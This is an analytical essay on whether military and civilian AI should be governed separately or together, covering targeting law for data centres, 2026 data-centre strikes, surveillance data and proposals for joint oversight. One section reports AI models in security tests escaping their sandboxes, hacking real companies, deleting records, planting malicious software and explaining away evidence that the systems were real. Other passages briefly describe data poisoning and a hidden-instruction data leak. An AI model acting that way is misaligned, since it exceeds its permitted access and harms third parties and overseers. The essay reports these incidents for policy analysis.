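One argument for separate governance is that a national security exception in a joint AI law could excuse civilian systems, such as a welfare agency's secret algorithm, as easily as weapons. This argument seems to have few open advocates, since campaigners mostly attack the EU's exclusion of national security from its AI Act. Trade law provides some evidence for it. The main treaty on trade in goods lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as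 an emergency in international relations. In 2018 the United States cited national security when it put tariffs on steel from allies, including Canada. In 2022 World Trade Organization panels rejected this defence in cases brought by other countries, and the US government replied that the panels had no authority to judge its security.

But a law can cover armies and still have narrow exceptions. The European Convention on Human Rights applies to soldiers, spies and police. It lets governments interfere with privacy for national security, but only if the interference has a legal basis and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights applied these conditions when it ruled against Britain's bulk interception of communications. An agency relying on an exception like this has to justify what it did, whereas under an exclusion like the EU AI Act's, it only has to show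 that the law doesn't apply.

The exclusion didn't keep the rest of the Act strict, since governments still obtained special permissions for police face recognition. A defender of the exclusion could reply that governments would have demanded more if the Act had covered their armies, but nobody can test that. The European example also depends on a court that is willing to question governments about security. Where judges usually defer to ministers, a broad exception may do as much harm as this argument predicts, and a full exclusion might be the better choice.

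### When a data centre becomes a military objective

The case for keeping military computing physically apart from civilian computing has firmer support in existing law. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on civilian objects and allows attacks only on **military objectives**, which Article 52(2) defines by two tests. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Schmitt (2026) stresses in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that civilian infrastructure loses its protection only if it meets both tests.

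The most important factors for a data centre are its current use and its intended future use, which the treaty calls its purpose. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* discusses several possibilities.

| Situation | Likely status |
|---|---|
| It stores military intelligence or runs AI for current operations | Military objective |
| An army will almost certainly use it for operations | Military objective |
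| It once trained a military model but no longer supports it | Civilian |
| Its owner has a contract with an army that uses other sites | Civilian |
| It stores staff records for park rangers | Civilian |
| The attacker merely suspects military use | Presumed civilian |

A model service, in which customers send requests to a model that a company hosts, has no separate status in targeting law. Whether any part of it can lawfully be attacked depends on which machines do the military work. If an army analyses targets through a commercial chatbot, the servers that answer its requests may become military objectives, but the developer's other data centres don't. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* explains that an attacker must assess each target individually, not a company, industry or network. This is difficult in practice because a cloud provider can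 move work between sites. The enemy may not know where that work is running, and neither may a hospital using the same service.

Lawyers also disagree about how much of a shared building becomes a target. Just Security treats the building and its networked servers as one military objective. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* assesses the building, the servers and the data separately. It considers the building and its support systems unlikely to be military objectives by nature unless they are an integral part of military infrastructure.

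### How proportionality limits an attack

Even when a target is lawful, the attacker must follow the rules on proportionality and precaution. Suppose an army analyses drone video on a tenth of the servers in a building, and a hospital and a bank use the rest. In the American and Israeli view, as Just Security describes it, the whole building is a military objective, so the loss of the civilian servers doesn't count as harm to civilian objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that promotes humanitarian law, would count that loss. It would also expect the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation that cuts off only the army.

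Both views count foreseeable indirect deaths and injuries. If patients will probably die because the hospital loses its records, the attacker has to weigh those deaths. Customers' loss of access to their bank accounts doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm, such as hunger. Lawyers haven't settled whether the loss of civilian data counts by itself. Much of the damage people would notice after such an attack may therefore be left out of the legal calculation.

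If the army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, an attacker gains less by destroying one data centre, so less harm to civilians is permissible. The attacker could gain much more if the data centre has scarce AI chips that the army needs for its operations.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone also damaged a third in Bahrain, though it may have been aimed at something else. Georgia Tech describes this as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. Kahn (2026) reports outages in banking and payments in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. In September, Amazon concluded that it couldn't recover customer data stored only at two of the sites.

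Iranian state television said the purpose of the strikes was to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. That would not be a lawful reason, because an attacker has to establish the military use first. Amazon supplies cloud services to the Pentagon, but American rules generally keep government data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, and no public evidence shows that any army used these three sites. Boulanin, in Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), judges that the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian and the strike unlawful. Just Security agrees that a strike on a purely civilian centre would be illegal but says there is too little public information to reach a definite verdict.

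According to SMEX, a digital rights organisation, Iran damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain again in March and April. SMEX also cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

Data centres became targets in the war in Ukraine too. On 8 October, Ukrainian drones hit a site in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that the attack injured nobody but shut the site down completely. Within a week, Ukraine struck two more Yandex sites and one in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Kyiv called the strikes retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications sites. Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026)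 lists taxi apps, digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors among the services affected. Sberbank said its own services kept running.

The three Yandex sites housed all of the company's working supercomputers, which train AI models, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Neither company has said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers. If the Russian army was using the sites for operations, they may have been lawful targets. Slowing Russia's AI industry would not be enough to justify the attacks, because the advantage has to be military. Retaliation would not justify them either, since Article 52 also forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and both countries are parties to the protocol.

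### The duty to separate

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires a defending government, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, to avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other precautions against the effects of attacks. Iran, Israel and the United States haven't joined the protocol, but customary law, which binds all states, contains similar rules on targeting and precautions.

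In *Taking care*, McKenzie and Massingham apply this duty to the design of digital infrastructure. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face once fighting starts.

An army can comply by using its own data centres, as South Korea does for sensitive defence documents and plans. Just Security notes that a North Korean attack on that system in 2017 didn't affect civilian services. An army that needs a commercial provider can ask for separate facilities, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon builds for the Pentagon. If it has to share a building, it can at least avoid one that also supports hospitals or banks.

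Under these rules, military use can turn a shared data centre into a lawful target, and an attack on it will usually harm the other users. If the army moves its work elsewhere, the enemy loses its legal grounds for attacking the civilian building. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) describes a similar danger in the Gulf war, where commercial data centres that support military AI might in some circumstances qualify as military objectives.

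Separation protects civilians only if the enemy knows about it and respects the law. Iran struck Amazon's sites without publishing evidence of military use, and in October its security chief threatened data centres in the Gulf again, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A belligerent that wants to damage an economy may attack civilian data centres whether or not an army uses them. In that case, spreading backups across countries may help more than separation. Ukraine moved critical government and banking work abroad in 2022, whereas Western sanctions and Russia's own digital independence policies have concentrated such work inside Russia.

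Armies also have reasons to share infrastructure with civilians. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it computing power and storage it couldn't otherwise obtain. The duty to separate applies only where separation is feasible, and feasibility takes military success into account, so a government can often claim that separation would be too burdensome. Even so, separation removes at least one reason for attacking a building full of civilian services. Physical separation doesn't require separate laws, and a government can't plan it well without knowing which civilian services share buildings with its army.

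### Separate models for military use

*Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues against armies running the same model as everyone else, even in their own data centres. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Whittaker heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

The proposal to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial models rests partly on the danger that an army or its enemies could use that data to find and track people. It also rests on the security weaknesses of **foundation models**, also called general-purpose models. Much of their training data comes from the public internet, so someone could plant web pages designed to make a model misbehave in particular situations, a technique called data poisoning. An attacker could also study the commercial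 version of a model to find weaknesses in a military system built on it.

They also criticise policies that focus on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or that regulate only models trained with enormous computing power. Armies already use AI for surveillance and targeting, and models below those computing thresholds can contribute to both.

Khlaaf and Myers West took the argument further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Engineers have long had to show that nuclear plants and defence systems keep the risk of serious failure below an accepted level. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of replacing this requirement with vaguer ideas of "safety" that make it easier to sell their models to armies, and argue that foundation models should meet the same standards as other defence systems.

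The main difficulty with separation is performance. A model that recognises submarines can learn from the navy's own recordings, but one that summarises reports in dozens of languages needs a huge amount of general text. If the military gets that text from the internet, it brings back much of the risk of poisoning. If it doesn't, its model will probably be much worse than commercial ones. Adapting a commercial model, as the Pentagon has done, keeps the performance but also the shared foundation that worries advocates of separation. Their case is therefore strongest for targeting, where the task is narrow and mistakes can kill people, and weaker for office work.

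This argument supports separate technology, but doesn't by itself support exempting armies from oversight. A model that only one army uses has fewer people looking for its faults, so it may need more outside testing than a commercial product. A government that followed the advice in full would also have to regulate both military and civilian AI, since it would need to control which models its army buys and what personal data companies use to train theirs.

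## What is the case for governing them together?

Even keeping military models separate from civilian ones requires rules for both armies and companies, and supporters of integrated governance think most problems with AI do too. They point to gaps between the existing regimes, personal data that armies gather long before any fighting, companies that sell to both military and civilian buyers, and civilian systems that can endanger peace even when no army is involved.

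### Gaps between the regimes

When separate rules cover similar military and civilian products, developers and agencies have a reason to choose the label with the lighter duties. Viveros Álvarez calls this "forum shopping", though her essay doesn't name a developer that has done it. She thinks the gaps between the rules are most dangerous in the grey zones between war and peace, where she expects autonomous systems to appear most often.

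The best-documented similar case involves Clearview AI, an American company that has collected tens of billions of images of faces from the public internet. A client uploads a photograph, and the software returns similar faces with related information. In 2022 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview about £7.5 million. Clearview replied that British data protection law didn't apply to it, because its clients were foreign agencies doing police and national security work.

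A tribunal accepted this defence in October 2023 because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains, Clearview's only clients were law enforcement and national security agencies outside Britain and the EU, and those agencies' contractors. The Upper Tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025. According to the summary of its ruling, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the exemption covers only activities that governments have kept under their own control. It doesn't extend to a private company whose work merely "intersects" with what its government clients do. The ICO (2025) welcomed the ruling, but Clearview has since received permission to appeal.

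The Clearview case shows that a private company can spend years outside a civilian law by pointing to its customers' work. Clearview hadn't mislabelled anything, since its clients were police forces and security agencies. The dispute concerned data protection law, not an AI act, and the case didn't depend on military use.

Government agencies have stretched the security label further. Spain's refusal to release the code of BOSCO, the program that decides who gets help with electricity bills, is probably the clearest example, because few people would normally consider an electricity subsidy a security matter. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* recounts that in 2019 the Spanish transparency group found errors in BOSCO that kept eligible people from receiving the subsidy. Civio had to wait until 2025 for a court to order access to the complete code, which could reveal whether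 there were other errors.

Serbia's government also cited national security to withhold a social services algorithm from the country's equality commissioner. But some of the cases that Prabu and Wisniak collect are hypothetical. For example, they discuss the AI cameras that France used to detect "abnormal behaviour" in crowds at the 2024 Olympics, but acknowledge that the government justified the cameras on grounds of public security, not national security. There seems to be no documented case of a developer relabelling a civilian product as military to avoid an AI law. This may be partly because there has been little to avoid, since the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Gaps are also hard to find from outside because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, outsiders can't tell an unpublished military rule from no rule.

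An opponent of integrated governance could still object that joint rules would have labels too. The AI Act distinguishes high-risk systems from others, so a company can try to avoid the heavier duties by arguing that its system isn't high-risk, without claiming a military purpose. Courts can also close a gap without a new regime by reading an exemption narrowly, as the Upper Tribunal did.

The objection is a good one, but a false military label is harder to correct than a false low-risk label. If a company wrongly describes its recruitment software as low-risk, the same regulator can examine the software and correct the label. If the company successfully describes it as military, that regulator loses its authority, and there may be no other regulator, or only one that may not publish its decisions. Courts are also an unreliable remedy. Judge Lin wrote in the Anthropic case that "the empty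 invocation of national security is not a blank check", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), but a month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's label under a different law.

### Where an army's data comes from

Besliu reports that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, has used Corsight's face recognition software together with Google Photos to help identify potential targets. Google Photos is a consumer service that most people use for family pictures. Corsight claims that its software can recognise someone when less than half of the face is visible.

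Humanitarian law mainly governs the last step of this process, when a commander decides whether to attack. Human rights law also governs the earlier steps. A court applying it could ask how the army obtained the face data, whether any law allowed this, and whether the army needed so much of it. These questions would matter even if the software never confused two people, or if the army collected the data in peacetime, when most of humanitarian law doesn't apply.

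In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta criticise the UN's June 2026 exchanges on military AI for neglecting these earlier steps. Joris works for ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, and the other two work for Privacy International. They write that over three days and thirteen sessions, most delegations affirmed that human rights law applies to military AI, but few examined what it requires. Speakers mentioned privacy and freedom of expression only in passing, and largely treated biometric records and movement patterns as neutral technical inputs, although these had often come from mass surveillance.

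Joris and her co-authors attribute this partly to the setting. The UN's disarmament office convened the exchanges and invited mostly specialists in humanitarian law to speak. Human rights officials spoke at side events. The authors also object that delegates tend to treat human rights as an ethical consideration, when they are binding law. An army that violates them may have to answer to a court.

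This account comes from campaigners who want human rights groups to have a larger role in the talks, and the official three-day agenda could hardly cover every body of law. But their main point doesn't depend on how the meeting went. Research, procurement and the collection of training data usually take place far from any battlefield, and human rights law applies to them as it does to other government work.

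The argument for governing military and civilian AI together is less convincing when it relies on General Assembly resolution 78/265, in which governments called on one another not to use AI that can't comply with human rights law. The resolution covers only non-military AI, so a defence ministry could reply that it never made this promise. Human rights treaties are a better basis for the argument because they have no such limit.

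Human rights law already applies to armies, and a military forum could help enforce it by inviting different experts. But better enforcement wouldn't remove the need to join the regimes, because human rights law is written in general terms such as "necessary" and "proportionate". An official who buys face recognition software needs to know what records to demand from the seller, and civilian AI and data protection laws already contain such details. A separate military forum would have to repeat that work, and it might choose weaker requirements.

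The more serious difficulty is that the United States and Israel, whose armies are among those that use AI most, dispute that human rights treaties bind their forces abroad. Joris et al. note that neither government took an active part in the exchanges. A joint framework based on human rights would therefore probably change the behaviour of European armies first.

Some campaigners also want more than the argument supports. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* asks governments not to use "defence" as a blanket justification for avoiding regulation, which follows directly from the argument. It also asks them to stop using AI in the use of force, including in decision-support systems, until they have agreed on rules and safeguards. On a plain reading, this would stop software that warns a commander about a school next to the target. Whether such a pause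 would protect civilians depends on how well the software works, which human rights law can't settle in advance.

### Companies with two kinds of customer

The companies that provide armies with cloud computing, chips, general-purpose models and maintenance often sell the same things to hospitals and banks. Yet Joris and her co-authors find that governments have imposed duties on these companies mainly through civilian instruments. The EU AI Act applies directly to those who develop and use certain systems. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires governments to ensure that private companies respect its principles, including privacy and accountability. The June exchanges were almost entirely about states' duties, and most of the large technology firms that sell to armies took no active part.

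The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover both military and civilian markets. Under them, every company should find out how its business might harm people's rights, prevent that harm and account for it. A company that sells targeting software has the same responsibilities as one that sells a payroll system. But the principles are voluntary. Without binding rules, a supplier's limits on military use can depend on what it manages to negotiate, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows.

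Suppose a developer sells the same document-search model to a health ministry and an army, and an attacker can make the model leak data by hiding instructions in a document. Only the developer can fully repair the flaw for both customers. A law that requires the developer to look for such flaws on behalf of the health ministry also benefits the army, though it may not apply to a model trained only for the army.

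*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* gives some support to this example by quoting the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and didn't recommend them for operations. But the paper's conclusion weakens the argument for simply extending civilian duties to military suppliers, because in this case the civilian side has more to learn from the military side. It argues that the tests AI companies now run can't show that a model is fit for defence work, and that the military's own engineering standards would have exposed the risks if anyone had applied them.

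Defenders of separate regimes say that military suppliers already have many duties, because an army can put any requirement it wants in a contract. Emanuele Gambula, a legal researcher, told Besliu that defence standards are in effect mandatory. He also pointed to shared European reference points, such as a common database of defence standards, but acknowledged that each government decides whether to adopt them.

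These duties are real, but the army that buys the system also enforces them. It can waive a requirement when it's in a hurry, and people harmed by the system usually can't enforce the contract. Outsiders also find it hard to learn what suppliers do. Besliu asked about FaRADAI, an €18 million EU defence project on AI for settings with little data. One participant, the German firm Hensoldt, also makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft. Hensoldt says nobody has used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. But it gave no substantive answer about FaRADAI and hasn't explained what would stop data or tools from passing between its military and civilian work.

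Joint duties would be harder on small firms. At a round table held by Boulanin and colleagues, small and medium-sized AI companies said it was difficult to carry out full risk assessments with few staff, and asked for checklists and simple ways to screen customers. A company of ten people that makes mapping software could struggle to work out how each foreign army might use it. Any developer, large or small, can also know only so much about a model running on a military network. It would therefore make sense to hold developers responsible for what they can control, such as documentation and security testing, and armies responsible for how they use the product.

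### Civilian AI as a threat to peace

The first three arguments are about military systems that depend on civilian ones. A fourth is that civilian AI can endanger international peace even when no army uses it. Boulanin and his co-authors published the fullest study of this in November 2025 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in a joint project with the UN's disarmament office and with EU funding.

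The researchers read the existing literature and held events between 2022 and 2025, including seven dialogues with people from different sectors, six private round tables with companies, five workshops for graduate students and four round tables with professors. More than 200 experts took part in the project. The study sorts the risks by how the harm comes about.

| Risk | How it arises | An example from the study |
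|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI in a harmful way that its developer didn't intend | Criminals used Claude to steal personal data, set ransoms and write threatening notes |
| Accidental | AI has harmful effects that nobody intended, either because it fails or because it works | Errors from chatbots fill the internet, and people stop trusting official information in a crisis |
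| Structural | The spread of AI changes economies, societies or the balance of power | Rapid job losses lead to unrest |

The link to peace sometimes depends on a long chain of events. In one accidental scenario, a cyberattack paralyses part of a country. People no longer know which sources to trust, so they blame a foreign state without good evidence, and politicians come under pressure to retaliate. Each step is plausible, but the study gives no case in which the whole sequence occurred.

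Boulanin and his co-authors also asked experts to rate their concern about misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 chose the maximum for political uses, such as deception and surveillance. Nine of 15 did so for cyberattacks, but only one of 14 for physical attacks. The researchers had chosen the experts themselves, and 15 people are too few to represent a field. The ratings show what worried some specialists but don't measure how often AI causes harm.

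AI researchers tended to stress what a new model could do for an attacker, while experts on biological weapons pointed out that an attacker would still need money, skill and a laboratory. The specialists disagreed much more about accidental and structural risks, where estimates depend on guesses about future AI.

The study finds that the effect of civilian AI on peace "falls between institutional chairs". Several UN bodies work on AI, but none can address the whole problem. Governments have the same difficulty. A ministry of economy or industry typically leads on responsible AI development and use by companies, while a cybersecurity agency handles hacking, an interior or justice ministry handles political manipulation, and a foreign or defence ministry handles weapons. According to a summary of the SIPRI yearbook chapter by Bruun and colleagues, in 2025 governments increasingly acknowledged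 the risks of both civilian and military AI but mostly discussed them in different forums.

However, Boulanin and his co-authors don't conclude that governments must merge these forums. They think better practice by developers could prevent or reduce most of the risks, and that governments can support this without a new treaty or agency. Their study is therefore good evidence that security officials should pay attention to civilian AI, but weaker evidence for a single regime.

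### AI models that broke into real systems

Events in 2026 gave the argument more concrete examples. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. The models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

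Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and later found a fourth. In each, a version of Claude was taking a security test in which it had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database.

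Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by pursuing the task recklessly and explaining away evidence that the systems were real. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent. The company found no sign that the models had worked together, hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the test.

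These were accidental risks in SIPRI's sense. A rule limited to military AI would not have covered them, because civilian companies were testing their own products. But the companies were testing an ability to break into computers, which armies also want. If a model had entered a foreign power grid during a crisis, that country's government might have mistaken it for a US attack. The intrusions in Anthropic's four cases were real, but nothing like that happened, so the danger to peace remains hypothetical.

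A supporter of separate regimes could point out that an ordinary civilian regulator could deal with most of this problem by requiring companies to cut their test systems off from the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. But a civilian regulator might have little idea which tests could alarm a foreign government, and it would have no obvious way to reassure that government that an intrusion was an accident.

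### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

The second case concerns the cryptography that keeps bank transfers, medical records and government messages private. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of it while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public, and say that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

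The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged a faster move to the newer standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies' findings prompted that warning. The companies are keeping their methods secret and plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027.

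This discovery would be hard to classify as civilian or military. The NSA, which is part of the US defence department, protects American communications and also spies on foreign ones. A hospital would have reason to change its software because of the same weakness that an intelligence service could use to read an enemy's messages. A regulator concerned only with civilian products, or an arms control forum concerned only with weapons, would see only part of the problem. Hospitals and banks in other countries rely on much of the same cryptography, but the companies' statement doesn't mention telling any other government in advance.

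There was a good reason for telling few people, because anyone who learned the details could use them to attack systems that hadn't yet changed, and a secret shared with 193 governments would be hard to keep. The companies also point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research, so a rival might find the same weaknesses anyway. The case therefore supports bringing civilian and military officials together within a government, or among governments that trust one another, more than it supports discussing everything in one world forum.

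It also shows that such cooperation is possible without a joint AI law, since the companies and the government arranged it among themselves. Outsiders can't judge how well they did it, because neither the companies nor the government has published the methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The arrangement also leaves the rest of the world dependent on the judgement of two companies and one government.

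### Would joining the regimes do more harm than good?

If security officials gain a say over civilian AI, they may treat ordinary research as a potential weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* predicts that governments will extend their controls on AI chips to software and algorithms. In January 2025, the United States issued a rule controlling the weights of advanced models, but later withdrew it. The cryptography case also supports this concern, since government officials helped decide what the public would learn about a mathematical discovery.

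Viveros Álvarez replies that her approach wouldn't "militarize" civilian development or "civilianize" military operations, and would only recognise that the same systems have both uses. Her intention can't guarantee which officials would dominate a joint body. Her better defence is that security concerns already influence civilian policy even though the regimes are separate. Prabu and Wisniak, for example, describe a French institute for evaluating AI that explicitly links the technology's development to national security. Civilian policy can also influence military policy. Joris and her co-authors want armies to accept principles that governments have already agreed for civilian AI. So the danger of militarisation depends largely on whether joint rules extend civilian safeguards to military work or military secrecy to civilian work.

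The second objection is that major powers could block civilian agreements as well as military ones. Viveros Álvarez herself notes that governments have used the consensus rule in the CCW as a "veto power", and they could do the same in a single forum for all AI if it had a similar rule. Her preferred solution, a world body able to enforce its rules, would need the consent of the same governments, and her essay doesn't explain how to get it.

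A supporter of integrated governance could answer that linking subjects sometimes makes agreement easier. A country that wants access to civilian technology may accept limits on weapons in return, as many did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But this works only if the major powers want something from the deal, and the United States now rejects the UN's role in governing either kind of AI. The objection is probably the strongest of the three for global negotiations. It has much less force against national laws, because a parliament that can regulate both companies and its own army can do so without American or Russian agreement.

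Finally, one set of rules may poorly fit very different uses. Soldiers may lawfully kill in situations where police officers may not, so a single rule for both would either forbid much of what is lawful in war or be dangerously loose for peacetime policing.

Viveros Álvarez answers that joining the regimes wouldn't erase the difference between war and peace. War and peace would each keep their own law, and the joint rules would form a "protective connective tissue" between them. For instance, the joint rules could require both the army and the police to document how they trained the same face recognition software, while each kept separate rules on when to shoot. This answer is convincing for the stages that military and civilian systems share, such as collecting data, training a model and testing it for security flaws.

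This argument is less convincing for some of the limits she proposes. One would ban generative AI from "any safety-critical system" in both war and peace. This could rule out a hospital's triage assistant and an army's tool for planning mine clearance, however well they performed. Joris and colleagues leave more room for differences between civilian and military uses. They would start from the principles that governments have accepted for AI in general and add special rules where military work needs them. An army would then need a lawful source for its data, as a police force does, and humanitarian law would still determine whom its soldiers may attack.

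## What would joint governance look like?

Proposals for governing military and civilian AI together range from an alert system between two governments to a world authority that could inspect both armies and companies. They are easier to compare when applied to a hypothetical product.

A small European firm makes software that analyses drone pictures of farmland. It licenses a general-purpose model from a large developer and trains it further on pictures of crops and livestock. Farmers buy the tool to count sheep and spot diseased plants. An army then orders a version that finds vehicles and people, and supplies classified pictures for the extra training. Two years later, the border police buy the army's version to look for people crossing a river at night.

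The army's version often mistakes a fishing rod or a hoe for a rifle. No farmer would notice this fault, because the farmers' version doesn't detect people.

Suppose that governance is fully separate. The EU's AI Act governs civilian uses, its high-risk duties are in force, and the civilian and military authorities share no information. The firm has few duties under the Act when it sells to farmers, because counting sheep isn't a high-risk use. The model's developer must document the model and tell firms that build on it what it can and can't do. The Act doesn't apply to the army's version. The army runs whatever tests it wrote into the contract, and humanitarian law governs how soldiers use the results.

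The sale to the border police brings heavy duties because the tool now detects people during border control. The firm must manage risks, show that the training data suits the purpose, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The police must assess how the tool could affect people's rights. But the army's pictures and test results are secret, so the firm has to reconstruct much of the documentation. The police may not learn about the fault until officers have drawn their guns on an angler.

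### Links between separate regimes

The mildest design leaves each law and forum in place and has the forums share definitions, warnings and test results. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is trying to do some of this through its new centre in Geneva. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), the institute's director, Robin Geiss, says the goal "is not a single, unified framework" but better coordination. His colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli adds that many of the most advanced practices in testing and risk management come from outside the security field, and that the centre should bring them into that field.

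The centre's planned products include a lexicon of AI security terms. Shared definitions matter because an army and a police regulator could each call the same tool "95 percent accurate" and mean different things. The army may count a missed fighter as the main error, while the regulator worries more about false alarms. According to UNIDIR, the centre's remit also includes dual-use problems, standards, and testing and evaluation. As a research centre, though, it can't require an army to hand over anything.

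Boulanin and colleagues suggest further links inside the UN. They want the new Scientific Panel to keep international peace and security as a standing agenda item, which could be difficult because the panel is not allowed to study military AI. They also propose a joint working group to coordinate AI work under the treaties on nuclear, chemical, biological and certain conventional weapons. Countries that can't afford their own testing laboratories could share facilities and experts, perhaps through the UN's telecommunications agency.

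Cybersecurity offers a precedent. All UN members have agreed on voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace and on measures to build confidence, including a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about an incident. In *From Cyberspace to AI*, Lopez Conte (2026) looks to this work for lessons that could apply to military AI.

The most prominent proposal for an AI alert system came from the United States. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it on 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. This criterion applies regardless of who owns the system, so an accident at a civilian company could count as much as one at a military laboratory.

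*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that the talks covered AI agents that escape control, and armed groups or criminals who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent thought Beijing was alarmed that Kimi, a Chinese model, had recently sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and he expected China to agree to the proposed notification system. But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Beijing hadn't said whether it would agree, and that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks. A month later, ABC News was still describing the system as a proposal.

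An alert system would have been useful in July if one of the American models that broke out of its test environment had entered a Chinese network, because Washington could have explained quickly that it was an accident. Beijing would still have had to believe the explanation, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies mistrust as one of the main obstacles. To work, the system would need an agreed definition of an incident, named officials on both sides and a deadline for reporting. Each government would also have to admit failures it might prefer to hide.

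In the invented example, links would change what people know but not their basic duties at the three sales. After an exercise in which the tool mislabels fishermen, the army could send the civilian regulator a short warning without the pictures. The regulator would pass it to the firm, and the police would ask for a summary of the army's tests before buying. This depends on the army choosing to report the fault, unless a law requires it to.

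### Military rules built on civilian ones

A more ambitious design would use civilian AI rules as the starting point for military ones. Persi Paoli suggested this at the UN's exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, during the one hour set aside for proposals about new rules. Joris and colleagues, who report his remarks, also want special rules only where military work needs them.

Under joint governance, the burden of argument would shift to the defence ministry, which would go through the civilian requirements one at a time and explain any that it couldn't follow. It could easily justify keeping a targeting tool's weaknesses secret, for example, but would struggle to explain why an army shouldn't keep a record of where its training data came from.

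The design doesn't need a treaty, because defence ministries already have ways to impose such requirements. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, describe several of them:

- **Procurement.** A call for tenders can demand documentation, tests for bias and attempts to fool the system. Firms that can't comply don't get the contract.
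- **Certification.** Armies already certify software for safety and cybersecurity, and could do the same for AI.
- **Doctrine and operating procedures.** These tell soldiers when they may use a system and what they must check first.
- **Ethics boards.** Lawyers, ethicists and experienced officers can examine a project while it is still an idea. France has had a permanent defence ethics committee since 2020.

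Persi Paoli and Afina turn to these tools partly because new treaties are now so hard to negotiate. They acknowledge that the tools vary greatly between countries and that governments align them only when this brings a military advantage, as within an alliance. A minister can also weaken internal rules without asking parliament. Procurement can remove limits as easily as it adds them, as the Pentagon did when it ordered "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

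The army's purchase of the drone tool would change most under this design. The AI Act requires the data for a high-risk system to suit the people and setting the system is meant for. If the army copied that rule into its contract, the firm would have to test the tool on pictures of ordinary people carrying ordinary things, and would probably find the fault. The firm would also have most of the file ready when the border police called.

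### Duties on developers, whoever the customer is

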